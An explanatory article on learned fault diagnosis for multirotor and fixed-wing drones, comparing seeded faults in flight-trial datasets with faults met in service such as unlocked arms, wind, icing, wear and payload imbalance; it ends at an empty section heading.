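# When flight-trial failures differ from failures in service: learned fault diagnosis for autonomous aircraft

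## How a fault-diagnosis model is built from flight trials

Fault diagnosis means working out from an aircraft's sensor readings whether a part is defective and, if so, which one. On an autonomous aircraft, software has to do this during the flight. Many recent designs use a machine-learning model for this. Engineers record flights with and without damage and fit a model to tell them apart, without specifying in advance how a broken propeller affects the data. Most recordings of damage come from trials in which people broke the aircraft on purpose, but after release the model has to recognise unplanned damage. Much of the published work uses small multirotors, which are drones with four, six or eight propellers.

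### One fault, from propeller to decision

A drone with six propellers clips a branch and loses the end of one blade. *Propeller Fault Detection and Isolation for Multirotor Drones* (Baldini, Felicetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard relation for a propeller's lift, f = cΩ², where Ω is the rotational speed and c is a coefficient that depends on the shape of the blade. Damage changes c. If c falls by a tenth, the propeller must turn about 5 per cent faster to carry the same load (1/√0.9 ≈ 1.05), and the flight controller, which constantly corrects height and attitude, speeds up the motor until the drone is level again. The broken propeller is also lighter on one side, and this imbalance causes severe vibration at high rotational speed, according to *Propeller damage detection, classification and estimation in multirotor vehicles* (2024). The faster motor and the vibration together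 produce a pattern in the sensor data that is the fault's signature.

The signature of a fault can be faint because common flight controllers compensate for small losses of thrust so well that the drone flies normally. A drone with more rotors than it needs also spreads the extra work over several of them, which Baldini and colleagues say makes the drone more robust but its faults harder to diagnose. Battery drain can be confused with blade damage, since the battery's voltage drops during the flight and, as with a damaged blade, the same motor command then produces less lift.

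Sensors already on board pick up whatever signature a fault leaves. An inertial measurement unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes) records shaking and rotation, and the electronic speed controllers that drive the motors report how fast each one turns. Software then cuts the readings into short stretches called windows. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues, 2026) uses 10-second windows with ten readings a second. Each window is a table of 100 rows and 18 columns. Twelve columns hold position, attitude, velocity and rate of rotation, with three numbers for each, and the other six hold the rotor speeds. The table goes into a convolutional neural network, a model that passes small filters over the numbers and combines the patterns they detect. The network outputs six numbers, one per rotor, each an estimate of how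 much of the blade is missing.

That model relied mainly on the motor speeds and the drone's motion, because its data captured little of the vibration. Sarker and colleagues balanced their cut propellers to suppress shaking that they considered unrelated to the fault, and ten readings a second are in any case too few to capture the shaking of a propeller that turns tens of times a second.

Other classifiers give a probability for each condition on a list, such as 0.90 for damage to propeller 3, 0.06 for a healthy aircraft and the rest spread over the other rotors. A rule written by the developer turns the output into an action, such as carrying on, returning to base or landing at once. *Unreal Success* (de Alvear Cárdenas and de Visser, 2024) gives the purposes of diagnosis in flight as adapting the control strategy and deploying emergency systems. On a drone, the emergency system can be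 a parachute. Identifying the right fault matters as much as detecting that there is one, because if the model reports damage to rotor 2 when rotor 3 is damaged, a controller that reduces the load on rotor 2 may increase it on rotor 3.

### Faults, anomalies and failures

The chipped propeller is a fault, a defect in a part or signal. A failure is the loss of a function the aircraft needs, such as the ability to hold its height. Many faults never cause a failure. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) places a third term between the two, the anomaly, which is a deviation from expected behaviour that may point to a fault or an approaching failure. A hard gust can produce an anomaly in a sound aircraft, while a small chip may produce almost none if the controller compensates well.

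Diagnosis has three parts. Detection establishes that a fault is present, identification names it (a damaged blade on rotor 3), and severity estimation estimates its size (a tenth of the blade gone). Huang, Zhu and Kopsaftopoulos (2026), in *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis*, carry out the three in that order, each with its own statistical procedure. The International Federation of Automatic Control uses "identification" differently. In its *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, the word means determining a fault's size and how it changes over time, and finding the fault's kind and location is called "isolation".

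### Which designs need examples of faults

The network of Sarker and colleagues is a classifier trained on faults labelled by severity as well as name. During training, a program runs thousands of windows through the network, compares each output with the known damage and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the difference. This design needs examples of every fault it is meant to identify. A classifier whose list contains only cut blades cannot output "bent motor shaft"; it will spread its probability over the faults on its list. Baldini and colleagues say that the data should come from the specific aircraft and include all the faults of practical interest, but that such data are often unavailable.

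A detector trained only on healthy flight avoids that requirement. The usual form is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) uses one as a baseline. It reduces 90 numbers that summarise a stretch of flight to 32, then expands them back to 90. After training on healthy flights, it rebuilds healthy data well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large error can trigger an alarm. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) justifies the approach on the grounds that it reduces the need for labelled fault data.

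One drawback is that the error rises for anything unfamiliar. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) lists both malfunctions and conditions absent from training among the causes. A detector fitted in calm air may therefore raise a false alarm in a strong wind. The error alone also doesn't identify the broken part. Although fitting the detector requires no faults, a developer still needs examples of faults to measure how many it catches.

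Baldini and colleagues use equations for the battery, motors, propellers and airframe to predict how a healthy drone should move under the current commands and battery voltage. A small neural network then classifies the pattern of residuals, the differences between prediction and measurement, to find the damaged propeller. Because the equations already account for falling battery voltage, the network does not have to learn to discount it. The method identified the damaged propeller in 95.04 per cent of cases, with damage as small as a 5 per cent loss of blade length. However, those cases were simulated flights, with simulated noise and deliberate errors in the model's parameters, so the result has not been confirmed on a real drone. The network still needs examples of faults, though a simulator can supply them, and the equations need careful measurements of the real motors and blades.

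### Where the examples come from

A seeded fault is one that testers introduce on purpose, in hardware, software or simulation. The most direct way to seed a fault is to cut a propeller and fly with it. Sarker and colleagues cut 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent off the blade tips of a propeller, fitted it to one rotor at a time and flew all 24 combinations of rotor and cut, in hover and on short missions. They chose a six-rotor aircraft partly because the five intact rotors could keep it stable. Huang and colleagues made smaller cuts, removing 2 to 10 millimetres from propellers 300 millimetres across, and flew 18 flights of about 250 seconds each around an outdoor figure-eight over a week.

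Engineers can seed a fault through software instead of physically damaging a part. *System Failure Injection*, a page in the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes commands that make sensors and other systems stop working, both on real aircraft and in simulation. The function is off by default, which is understandable because one example in the manual stops a motor in mid-flight without warning to the rest of the system. Such a command sets the exact moment of the fault, but the fault is abrupt, whereas a worn bearing would develop one slowly.

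Simulation can produce fault data without risking a crash. Karkadakattil (2026), in *Physics-Informed Telemetry Simulation and SHAP-Based Explainable Machine Learning*, generated readings for a healthy drone and added four faults: a drifting gyroscope, a sagging battery, a weakening motor and jumps in satellite position. Gyroscope drift, for instance, is the healthy signal plus a term that grows steadily with time, so the simulated fault is only as realistic as that formula. Large public collections also rely on simulation. *RflyMAD*, by Le, Jin and colleagues, covers 11 types of fault, but Huang and colleagues observe that most of its recordings come from simulation, some of it with real flight hardware connected, and only a minority from flights.

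Natural faults, which nobody introduced, are rare. Kabaoglu and Sariel estimate that a team may need hundreds of flights to encounter one natural anomaly. If the rate were one in 200 flights, collecting 50 examples would take about 10,000 flights, and the examples would be spread over many different faults. Huang and colleagues flew 18 flights in a single week, 15 of them with damage of known size and location. This difference largely explains why seeded faults dominate.

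Danger and cost explain much of the rest. Seeding a fault in flight is risky and expensive, as Karkadakattil points out, and can destroy the aircraft. Testers therefore tend to seed faults that a drone can survive and simulate the others. Waiting for severe faults to occur naturally would be no safer, and the testers would not be ready for them.

Some faults occur naturally during trials. *A Compound Fault Labeling and Diagnosis Method* (2021) uses data from three test flights of the TYW-001, a fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft with a take-off weight of 1,500 kilograms. The aircraft's built-in test equipment frequently raised several alarms at once. Because no one had introduced the faults deliberately, there was no record of what was wrong and when.

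### Labels, windows and scores

Researchers who seed a fault by cutting a rotor blade know which rotor is damaged and how much of the blade is missing. *ALFA*, a dataset of 47 autonomous fixed-wing flights, also records the time and type of each fault. For the TYW-001, the developers had to work out the labels afterwards. The built-in alarms missed many faults and raised many false alarms, and manual labelling was slow and imprecise about when a fault began. The developers therefore matched combinations of simultaneous alarms against maintenance experience and an engineering analysis of how the aircraft can fail. They reduced 98 combinations to 49 fault classes and checked 200 data points from each flight by hand. An error in that matching would appear in both the training and test labels, so test scores could not reveal it.

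Windows also need a labelling rule, because a fault can begin partway through one. Karkadakattil used windows of 50 readings, each starting 10 readings after the one before, and labelled a window faulty if even one of its readings fell within a fault. This rule ensures that brief faults are labelled, but it also means that some windows labelled faulty consist almost entirely of fault-free readings.

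The developer then divides the labelled windows into a training set, used to fit the model, and a test set, used to score it. Sarker and colleagues randomly assigned 80 per cent of their windows to training and tested on the rest. For each rotor, the estimate fell within one percentage point of the true damage in more than 99 per cent of test windows, and all six estimates did so together in 96.39 per cent. The second figure is more informative because at most one rotor was damaged at any time, so a model that output "no damage" for every rotor would still have an average per-rotor accuracy of at least five in six.

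Karkadakattil's score shows the same effect more clearly. The model, which only separates healthy windows from faulty ones, reached an accuracy of 99.33 per cent on 299 test windows. Only 27 of those were faulty, so a model that labelled every window healthy would have scored 91 per cent. Recall, the share of real faults that a model detects, is the better measure when faults are rare. This model detected 25 of the 27 faulty windows, a recall of 0.93, and its only errors were the two it missed.

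Random division also puts closely related data in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring windows in Karkadakattil's data share 40 of their 50 readings, and with 70 per cent of windows in the training set, about nine test windows in ten have at least one immediate neighbour there. The TYW-001's developers split individual data points from the same three flights at random. Since such recorders generally store more than 20 points a second, a test point often lies a fraction of a second from a training point. Their best model scored above 0.99. A high score under these conditions is evidence that the signature exists and that the model has found it in those flights, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform on the next flight. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* uses a stricter method, a simple form of withheld test that keeps one entire flight out of training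 at a time.

### From the trial to the service

Even a whole withheld flight belongs to the same trial campaign. To compare that campaign with later use, a developer has to describe the failure profile and operating conditions of both. The failure profile covers which faults occur, how often, in what conditions and with what effect on the sensors. The operating conditions are the weather, places, missions, payloads and aircraft states in which the system is meant to work. Aviation regulators call these conditions the operational design domain. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) describes how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes this domain central to its approach to learned systems, where it also governs data management. A dataset is representative of a particular use to the extent that it matches the failure profile and operating conditions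 expected in that use, so the same recordings may represent summer crop surveys well but winter parcel delivery badly.

Sarker and colleagues flew one hexacopter over an open field in calm wind, with clean, balanced cuts of up to 20 per cent to the propeller of one rotor at a time. The test plan set how often each fault appears in the data, so those frequencies don't show how often blades break. Sarker and colleagues call for tests with larger cuts, such as 30 per cent, with bent propellers, ageing motors and faulty sensors, and with other payloads, speeds and weather. A delivery operator would meet several of these in its first winter. The model scores above 99 per cent per rotor, and the operator needs to know how much of that score will hold for the faults that its own aircraft develop.

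## How failures in trials differ from failures in service

Companies seldom publish their flight-trial records, so public datasets give the clearest view of what trials capture. Four well-known datasets contain faults that researchers introduced deliberately, while UAV-SEAD, from 2026, contains only problems that arose on their own.

### What the public datasets contain

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University flew the 47 flights of *ALFA* at a single airport near Pittsburgh, using an electric model aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan. They modified the autopilot so that a command from the ground could stop the engine or hold a rudder, elevator or aileron in one position. The abstract lists 23 engine shutdowns and 24 control-surface faults, and Kabaoglu and Sariel repeat those figures, but the paper's count by type is 23 engine shutdowns, 14 control-surface faults and 10 flights with no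 fault. *TGTV* (2026), which trains a fault detector on the same flights, lists 36 with a fault, 10 without and one unlabelled. Only 13 of the 79 recorded minutes follow a fault, and recordings continue for less than 16 seconds on average after an engine shutdown.

RflyMAD is far larger, with 5,629 cases, but only 497 of them are real flights. Le and colleagues flew three sizes of quadcopter, weighing about 1, 2 and 4 kilograms, at their test ground in Hebei province, China. Of the real flights, 231 have weakened motors, 182 have sensor faults and 84 have no fault. Only the simulated cases include damaged propellers, low battery voltage, wind and lost loads. The real flights also include fewer severe faults, which Le and colleagues attribute to cost.

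Two smaller datasets do include flights with physically damaged propellers. For *UAV-FD*, Baldini, D'Alleva and colleagues (2023) flew a six-rotor drone outdoors 18 times, 12 of them with a chipped blade. They also changed the autopilot software to record vibration at a higher rate than usual and measured the true speed of each motor. PADRE, also from 2023, contains only accelerometer and gyroscope readings, taken from 20 indoor flights of a Parrot Bebop 2, a small consumer quadcopter, with chipped edges and bent tips on its blades. Pilots flew both drones by hand, so the data reflect the pilots' corrections as well as the flight controllers'.

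| Dataset | Aircraft | Real flights | Faults or anomalies | Origin | Place and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ALFA* | One fixed-wing model | 47 | Engine off; stuck rudder, elevator or ailerons | Seeded in software | Outdoors, one airport; on-board wind estimates |
| RflyMAD, by Le and colleagues | Three quadcopters | 497, plus 5,132 simulated | Weak motors; sensor noise; errors in five kinds of sensor | Seeded in software | Outdoors, one test ground; wind measurements |
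| *UAV-FD* | One six-rotor drone | 18 | Chipped blades | Seeded by hand | Outdoors |
| PADRE | One quadcopter | 20 | Chipped edges and bent tips on blades | Seeded by hand | Indoors |
| UAV-SEAD, by Kabaoglu and Sariel | Six quadcopter configurations | 1,396 | Errors in estimated position, altitude or motion; mechanical and electrical problems | Natural | Mostly indoors |

Researchers also chose the mix of faults in the seeded datasets when they planned the tests. Engine shutdowns make up 62 per cent of the faults in *ALFA* because its creators wanted enough examples of one fault for machine learning.

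### UAV-SEAD and its natural anomalies

Kabaoglu and Sariel assembled 1,396 flight logs, a little over 52 hours of flying, from quadcopters that researchers had designed and built. The aircraft flew in warehouses, sports halls and hangars, and sometimes outdoors, and nobody injected faults. The logs cover both development and later operation, so some come from immature designs.

The dataset concerns state estimation, in which an autopilot calculates the aircraft's position, orientation and speed. The autopilot software, PX4, combines sensor readings using an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next state from the last one, then corrects the prediction with new measurements, giving more weight to sensors assumed to be more precise. Experts looked for stretches in which the estimate drifted, jumped or jittered in ways that did not match the aircraft's real motion, and sorted them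 into four classes.

| Label | Flights | Time marked as anomalous | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | None | |
| External position | 197 | 77 minutes | Poor light, fast manoeuvres, errors in mapping software |
| Altitude | 78 | 26 minutes | Pressure changes, reflective surfaces, poor calibration |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 13 minutes | Vibration, loose parts, failing motors, voltage drops |
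| Global position | 41 | 36 minutes | Weak or reflected satellite signals, radio interference |
| Uncategorised | 141 | Not marked | Too little evidence to assign a class |

"External position" means a position from cameras, laser scanners or radio beacons, which a drone needs indoors because satellite signals are weak there. The labels add up to 1,404 because some flights have more than one. The 900 normal flights are 64 per cent of the logs, and the paper's figure of 71.91 per cent is their share of flying time.

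Mechanical and electrical problems, the class closest to the cut blades and weakened motors of the seeded datasets, account for only about 8 per cent of the anomalous time. In one example, the drone sank while its thrust rose, its motors reached their limits and its current spiked. In an example from the external-position class, the estimated position drifted sideways and then snapped back to zero, although the drone had barely tilted. Kabaoglu and Sariel suspect that the filter was poorly tuned. No part was broken, and a model trained on damaged propellers would have no suitable label for the problem.

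The counts also depend heavily on where the aircraft flew. Satellite position data cover about 4.6 hours of flying, while external position data cover 51.5 hours. Global-position anomalies occupy about 13 per cent of the time with satellite data, though this figure is based on 41 flights and is a rough guide at best. External-position anomalies occupy about 2.5 per cent of the time with external data. The dataset still contains nearly five times as many flights with external-position anomalies as with global-position anomalies, because the aircraft mostly flew indoors. An operator that flies the same aircraft entirely outdoors on satellite navigation should expect a very different mix.

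Labels for natural data are less precise than those for seeded data. In UAV-SEAD they mark regions of interest rather than the exact start or end of an anomaly, as Kabaoglu and Sariel acknowledge. They also describe behaviour without identifying the faulty part. A developer can therefore use UAV-SEAD to test whether a detector picks up natural anomalies, but much less easily to test whether a classifier identifies the right component.

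Kabaoglu and Sariel compare their collection, UAV-SEAD, with ten others. By their count, the ten contain 1,005 real flights in total, fewer than UAV-SEAD alone. None of the ten consists solely of natural faults. Two come entirely from simulation. Two contain no faults at all and appear in the comparison because their recordings are useful for navigation research. For the rest, researchers cut propellers, disturbed sensor signals or triggered faults in software. The comparison describes each environment only as indoor, outdoor, enclosed outdoor or simulated, which is too coarse to show whether the data include frost or a strong crosswind.

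### What service records add

To know how often each fault occurs in service, a developer needs counts of faults and hours flown, but public records mostly cover accidents. The United Kingdom's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, or AAIB (2025), publishes lists of drone occurrences that it records without a full investigation. In one entry, a camera drone filming inside a building lost its satellite position, wandered and hit a wall. Other entries concern faults or hazards that none of the seeded datasets contains. A battery came loose from a model jet because of a faulty connector, a police drone recording a traffic collision caught its rotors in cordon tape, and a Matrice 300, a commercial quadcopter, fell "without warning" from the sky.

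These lists are useful for finding faults that a trial omitted, but they cannot be used to calculate failure rates. Each entry gives a date, an aircraft type, a place and a short account, but not the flying hours or the age of the part that broke. The AAIB relies largely on what the aircraft's commander reported and says that it cannot assure the accuracy of the information. The lists are also unlikely to include the early faults for which a diagnosis model would be most useful, such as a small chip in a blade, because the flight controller compensates for them and nobody may notice.

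Some crashes stay out of public view for months. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Taylor police drone crashes, department says online video is fake*, a police drone in Taylor, Michigan, crashed in July 2025 after losing contact with its pilot, and the public learned of it only when a local news site obtained the records through a freedom-of-information request. An operator with its own maintenance logs will usually have better statistics than anyone working from published accident reports.

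No public evidence links any accident in these records or described below to a learned diagnosis model. The accidents are evidence of the faults and conditions that aircraft meet in service, but experiments are needed to find out how models respond to them.

### Calm days and sheltered places

Test teams can choose to fly in calm air, which makes a seeded fault safer and its signature easier to see, but the resulting data contain little wind. *DronePropA*, a dataset of 130 flights with defective propellers, is an extreme case. All the flights were indoors, on paths such as the sides and diagonals of a square one metre across, or climbs to a height of 0.8 metres. Indoor testing is common in other research too. At least seven of the studies reviewed by Sarker and colleagues relied mainly on tests in a laboratory, on a test stand or in indoor flight.

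Emergency services can't always wait for better weather. Dorset Police flew a DJI Matrice 210 at 120 metres over Poole in gusts of almost 40 miles an hour, which exceeded the manufacturer's suggested limits, and the drone crashed into a house. DroneXL (2022) reports from the AAIB's investigation that one of the drone's two batteries had also been off since shortly after take-off. *ALFA* permits at most one fault in each processed flight, and Sarker and colleagues damaged one rotor at a time in calm wind, so neither dataset could include this combination of a power problem and severe weather.

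Wind affects the same readings that reveal a damaged rotor. A multirotor leans into a steady wind to hold its position, and the flight controller changes individual motor speeds to keep it there. Gusts cause further brief corrections. The speed pattern of a damaged rotor may still be present, but it is mixed with larger changes caused by the wind.

The Beihang Reliable Flight Control Group recorded wind speed and direction for the real flights in RflyMAD. Few other details about a trial are as easy to record, and they let later users check which winds the flights cover.

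### Clean damage and messy damage

Testers want to know exactly what they have broken, so they use measured damage that they can repeat. *DronePropA* covers edge cuts, cracks and surface cuts, each at three severity levels. Natural damage does not fit neatly into such types and levels. A blade that hits a branch may lose an irregular piece, bend near the tip and crack near the hub, and the same impact may loosen the motor mount.

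Failures in trials and in service also differ in timing. When a researcher fits a cut propeller before take-off, the aircraft is damaged for the whole flight. In March 2019, by contrast, a DJI Inspire 2 was returning from a surveillance flight over Chobham Common, Surrey, when an object, probably part of a propeller blade, came off it (AAIB, 2019). The drone then yawed unexpectedly and descended out of control. The abrupt change from sound to broken is part of the fault signature, and *UAV-FD* and PADRE cannot contain it because their blades were already damaged before take-off.

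*ALFA* and the real flights in RflyMAD capture faults that start in the air, but those faults exist only in software, which alters their signature. Le and colleagues multiply or offset the autopilot's signals, and one of their test faults cuts a motor's thrust from 100 to 85 per cent. Suppose the software passes on only 85 per cent of the command. To hold height, the flight controller raises its command by roughly 18 per cent (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18), and the motor returns to about its healthy speed. Because the motor and propeller are both sound, the motor draws its usual current and neither part vibrates more than before.

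A real cut blade makes the motor spin faster and causes vibration. A worn bearing doesn't change the blade's shape but adds friction, so the motor draws more current at the same speed. All three faults reduce the thrust a rotor produces for a given command, and a dataset might label them all "weak motor" even though the sensors would record a different pattern for each.

None of the four seeded datasets records a physical part breaking in mid-flight. A mechanism that snapped a blade on command would be dangerous to build and would change the aircraft's weight and balance. Software faults can start in the air and cut blades have a realistic physical effect, so a developer who combines them can cover more of the fault's signature than with either alone.

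### Assembly and maintenance

The people who fly research aircraft often built them, and they usually inspect the hardware closely between tests. The operator of a commercial or police drone may have a different main job and may be taking the drone out of its case at four in the morning.

On 1 June 2026, police were using a DJI Matrice 300 to search for suspects in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire. The drone weighs more than seven kilograms and has folding arms, each with a motor at the end. UKNIP (2026), a British news site, reports the AAIB's findings on the crash. A little over four minutes into the flight, at about 380 feet, the pilot's controller displayed a warning to land and check that the arms were secure. The pilot turned the drone back. Nine seconds after the first warning, the controller displayed several more, including a propulsion fault and an instruction to make a forced landing.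 The drone spun out of control and fell onto a residential street without hurting anyone.

Three of the four locking collars were still secure in the wreckage, but the one on the rear right arm had come off its thread. DJI concluded that the arm had not been correctly installed. The state of the collars supports this conclusion, although DJI, as the manufacturer, had an interest in reaching it. The police checklist did not require pilots to check the locks before each flight. The pilot had positioned the arms at the start of his shift, and nobody specifically checked the locks again before the accident flight.

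The fault was already known by then. AAIB's *DJI Matrice 300* (2022) explains that a collar slides along the arm and twists to lock, holding the hinge in place. In that earlier accident, one collar was loose and had moved outwards. AAIB's *DJI Matrice M300* (2022) describes another arm folding early in a flight, which made the thrust uneven and caused a loss of control.

The same defect, an unlocked arm, showed itself differently in each flight. Over Blacon, Chester, in November 2021, witnesses heard a "cutting noise" just after launch, and the drone dropped before the crew could make its airborne checks, according to AAIB (2022). Three months earlier, at Cam in Gloucestershire, a drone stopped responding as it approached its landing site after completing a search. The AAIB thinks an unlocked arm may have caused one rotor's thrust to vary, although the damage did not prove it. In Nottinghamshire,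 the first sign came four minutes after take-off. A test team that introduced this fault only once, in one way, would record only one of these patterns.

Timing also matters in model design. Sarker and colleagues use ten-second windows. In Nottinghamshire, a window containing only data from after the first warning would have been complete a second too late, after the further warnings had appeared. *TGTV* uses four-second windows and produces a new one every half-second, which would have left more time. Either system might still have missed an unlocked arm, because neither had examples of one.

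After the crash, the police operator required checks of the folding arms before take-off. If crews follow the new procedure, this fault should become rarer in that fleet even though the aircraft hasn't changed. Which faults occur, and how often, depends on how people look after the aircraft, so a checklist change can make last year's fault counts out of date.

### Pilots who keep out of trouble

Trial records also lack the situations that the crew kept the aircraft out of. During the *ALFA* flights, a safety pilot stood ready, and the disabled engine and control surfaces began to work again as soon as he took control. The researchers left out faults from which he might not have recovered, such as an elevator stuck fully down. The processed recordings contain only autonomous flight, so they show the first seconds of survivable faults but not how a fault develops when no one intervenes.

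Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, calls a related effect a human filter. Records of human driving lack the situations that drivers know to avoid, but an automated car may drive into them. His argument is about ground vehicles, but the same mechanism applies to drones. If a test pilot hears a motor running rough, they land and replace it. An experienced operator postpones a flight when the clouds look icy. In both cases, the fault that would have developed never appears in the flight records.

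Once an autonomous aircraft takes over those decisions, it may fly on with the rough motor. More data from careful pilots will not fill this gap, because they cancel or cut short the flights in which the fault would develop. Developers can partly correct for this by recording cancelled flights, early landings and parts that maintenance staff replaced on suspicion. These records contain little information about the later fault signature, but they show where people intervened.

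Crews influence what the sensors record, even in an emergency. On 9 November 2024, the operators of a French Navy Camcopter S-100, an uncrewed helicopter, noticed a high engine temperature while it hovered near a ship in the Gulf of Guinea. They attempted a circuit to let the engine cool, according to Aerossurance's *Schiebel Camcopter S-100 Water Impact* (2026), but the aircraft came down in the sea. Had they landed immediately, the log would have contained a mild anomaly and no loss. The high temperature was also an early sign of trouble, which the 23 engine shutdowns in *ALFA* lack because the engine stops on command.

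### Age, payload and replacement parts

A week of trials ages an aircraft very little. The processed flights in *ALFA* total 79 minutes, and a delivery drone that made ten 15-minute flights a day would fly nearly twice that in one day. Bearings roughen and connectors loosen over many more hours than this, and batteries gain internal resistance with repeated charging. Some faults are therefore very unlikely to occur in a short trial, however many aircraft take part, and the healthy data come from machines that are nearly new. An old but serviceable motor may vibrate more than any motor the model was trained to classify as normal.

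Direct evidence on wear is hard to find in public accident summaries because they rarely give a part's age. The AAIB lists a case in which an FX2.6, an uncrewed aircraft, flew from a Yorkshire airfield to an oil and gas platform and back, and an engine failed at low idle on the final approach. It is unclear from the short account whether wear was responsible. But the fault occurred after a long working flight and at a low power setting, a combination that a short test near the airfield might never reach.

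A payload that adds 10 per cent to an aircraft's weight makes every rotor turn about 5 per cent faster. A rotor whose blades have lost a tenth of their lift coefficient speeds up by a similar amount. If the payload is evenly placed, it is fairly easy to tell from a single damaged rotor because all the speeds rise together.

An off-centre payload is more troublesome. In the middle-sized RflyMAD quadcopter, whose motors are 450 millimetres apart on the diagonal, a centre of gravity 16 millimetres too far forward puts about 10 per cent more load on each front rotor. The front rotors then turn about 5 per cent faster and the rear ones about 5 per cent slower. Kabaoglu and Sariel describe this kind of imbalance as a source of natural anomalies and say it also biases the accelerometer readings. A camera on a longer bracket could cause such a shift, but a trial that used one balanced payload would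 include no healthy flights with that imbalance.

Parts also change after release. According to Aerossurance, the French Navy's S-100 suffered a known failure mode while a product improvement was still being rolled out across the fleet. During such a rollout, two aircraft of the same model can have different chances of the same fault. In the Taylor crash, the manufacturer, BRINC, blamed a rare communication failure between the battery and the drone, and replaced all the police department's batteries. The replacement should make that fault rarer, but the new batteries may also behave differently under load, which would change what healthy flight looks like.

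Sensors and logging can also differ between trials and service. *UAV-FD* needed a customised autopilot to record motor speeds and high-rate vibration data, and *ALFA* needed modified software to record some readings 20 to 25 times a second. A production aircraft may log less often to save storage, or lack motor-speed sensors altogether. A model that depends on these readings would then lose part of the fault signature, even if the fault itself were the same.

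### Radio links and satellite navigation

Trial sites tend to have open sky and a short radio path, while cities have neither. Satellite signals reflect off buildings and arrive late, other transmitters interfere with reception, and a receiver may lose its position altogether indoors, as the camera drone did when it hit the wall. Kabaoglu and Sariel observe that such errors usually appear as sudden jumps in position.

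RflyMAD has only 20 real flights with satellite-position faults. Le and colleagues created these faults by scaling the signal or adding an error to it, which gives good control over the size of the error but leaves the receiver healthy. In a street with tall buildings, position errors change as the drone moves, and the receiver may report fewer satellites and lower confidence at the same time. The artificial errors lack these signs unless someone adds them. A model may then learn to detect wrong positions that come with perfect reception, a combination that is rare outside a trial.

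Lost radio contact is difficult to interpret because several faults can produce it. In the Taylor crash, police reported an interrupted signal and a failure to reconnect after 120 seconds. BRINC traced the accident to the connection between battery and aircraft, although these symptoms would naturally suggest radio interference. Other cases remain unexplained in the public record, such as a small model aircraft that lost its link in a London park in August 2025 and flew on past a tree line. The AAIB's brief entry on it gives no cause. If an operator labels every such event "radio fault", a model trained on those labels will learn the operator's guess.

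### How climate reaches the sensors

A healthy aircraft's readings change with season and location, and some of these changes resemble damage. Standard physical relations give a good estimate of their size. The figures below are calculated for simple conditions, so those for a real aircraft will differ.

The effect of thin air is the easiest to calculate. The lift coefficient c is proportional to air density. At 1,000 metres, the standard atmosphere is about 9 per cent less dense than at sea level, so every rotor has to turn about 5 per cent faster. Compared with 15 °C, rotors turn about 3 per cent faster at 35 °C and about 4 per cent slower at −10 °C. A model that has learned to treat 5,000 revolutions a minute as normal in hover could therefore receive speeds between about 4,800 and 5,250 from an aircraft with no fault. Comparing each rotor with the others removes much of this effect, but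 it would not help detect damage that affects them all equally, such as a layer of ice on every blade.

Cold also raises the internal resistance of a lithium battery, which lowers the voltage that reaches the motors. That voltage is V = E − IR, where E is the battery's voltage without load, I the current and R the resistance. A 16-volt battery that supplies 25 amperes through 0.02 ohms delivers 15.5 volts. If cold doubles the resistance, it delivers 15.0. A motor's speed at a fixed command falls roughly in proportion to the voltage, here by about 3 per cent, and lift falls by about 6 per cent. The flight controller compensates with a higher command.

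Whether that matters depends on the model's inputs. Sarker and colleagues recorded current, voltage and temperature but gave their network the measured motor speeds and the drone's motion. A weaker battery changes the command needed to reach a given motor speed, but commands are not among the network's inputs, so the battery should have little effect on them as long as the motors have power in reserve. Thin air would still change the inputs. A model that compares commands with motion, however, may mistake a cold battery for a loss of lift. RflyMAD has low-voltage faults that could help to train such a model, but only in simulation, with 20 cases in each of its two simulated collections.

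Hot weather raises motor temperature directly, because a motor can only cool towards the temperature of the surrounding air. On a day that is 20 degrees warmer, the motor starts 20 degrees closer to its limit. The warmth also raises the electrical resistance of the copper windings by about 8 per cent, so the same current produces more heat, and the thinner air requires a higher speed. A temperature that would indicate a failing motor in April can therefore be normal in August. The high reading on the Camcopter came from an engine fault in warm equatorial waters. Aerossurance reports that the engine had a known failure mode and gives no indication that the climate caused the fault.

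On a fixed-wing aircraft, ice and water can corrupt the airspeed reading. A pitot tube faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and the autopilot subtracts the pressure of the still air around the aircraft. The difference, Δp, gives the speed as v = √(2Δp/ρ), where ρ is the air density. If ice closes the inlet but leaves the drain hole open, the trapped air escapes and the reading falls towards zero. If both openings freeze, the pressure inside the tube stays fixed and the reading stops responding to changes in airspeed.

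At 25 metres a second near sea level, the pressure difference Δp is about 383 pascals. If the aircraft climbs 30 metres, the outside pressure drops by about 360 pascals while the pressure in the tube stays the same. The difference nearly doubles, and the autopilot calculates a speed of 35 metres a second although the aircraft has not accelerated. It may then slow the aircraft until the wing no longer produces enough lift. During a descent, the reading would fall instead. A seeded fault that freezes the airspeed value or adds a constant error does not reproduce this error, because the natural error depends on the aircraft's height. The aircraft in *ALFA* has a pitot tube, but the dataset has no sensor faults, and the sensor faults in RflyMAD do not include airspeed.

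In 2009 ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of Air France flight 447, a crewed Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The airspeed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew then lost control. Small drones fly lower and more slowly than an airliner and may have no probe heating, so ice will form under different conditions.

Dust damages a motor much more slowly. Fine grit that gets into a bearing scratches the surfaces on which the balls run. Friction rises slightly at first, and then the bearing begins to vibrate at frequencies that depend on its geometry and speed. An accelerometer with a high sampling rate can detect this vibration, while a slow log may show only a gradual increase in current. The 18 flights in Huang and colleagues' week of trials lasted about 75 minutes in total, and a drone that surveys quarries can spend longer than that in dust in a single morning.

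## Why a model misses faults when the failure profile changes

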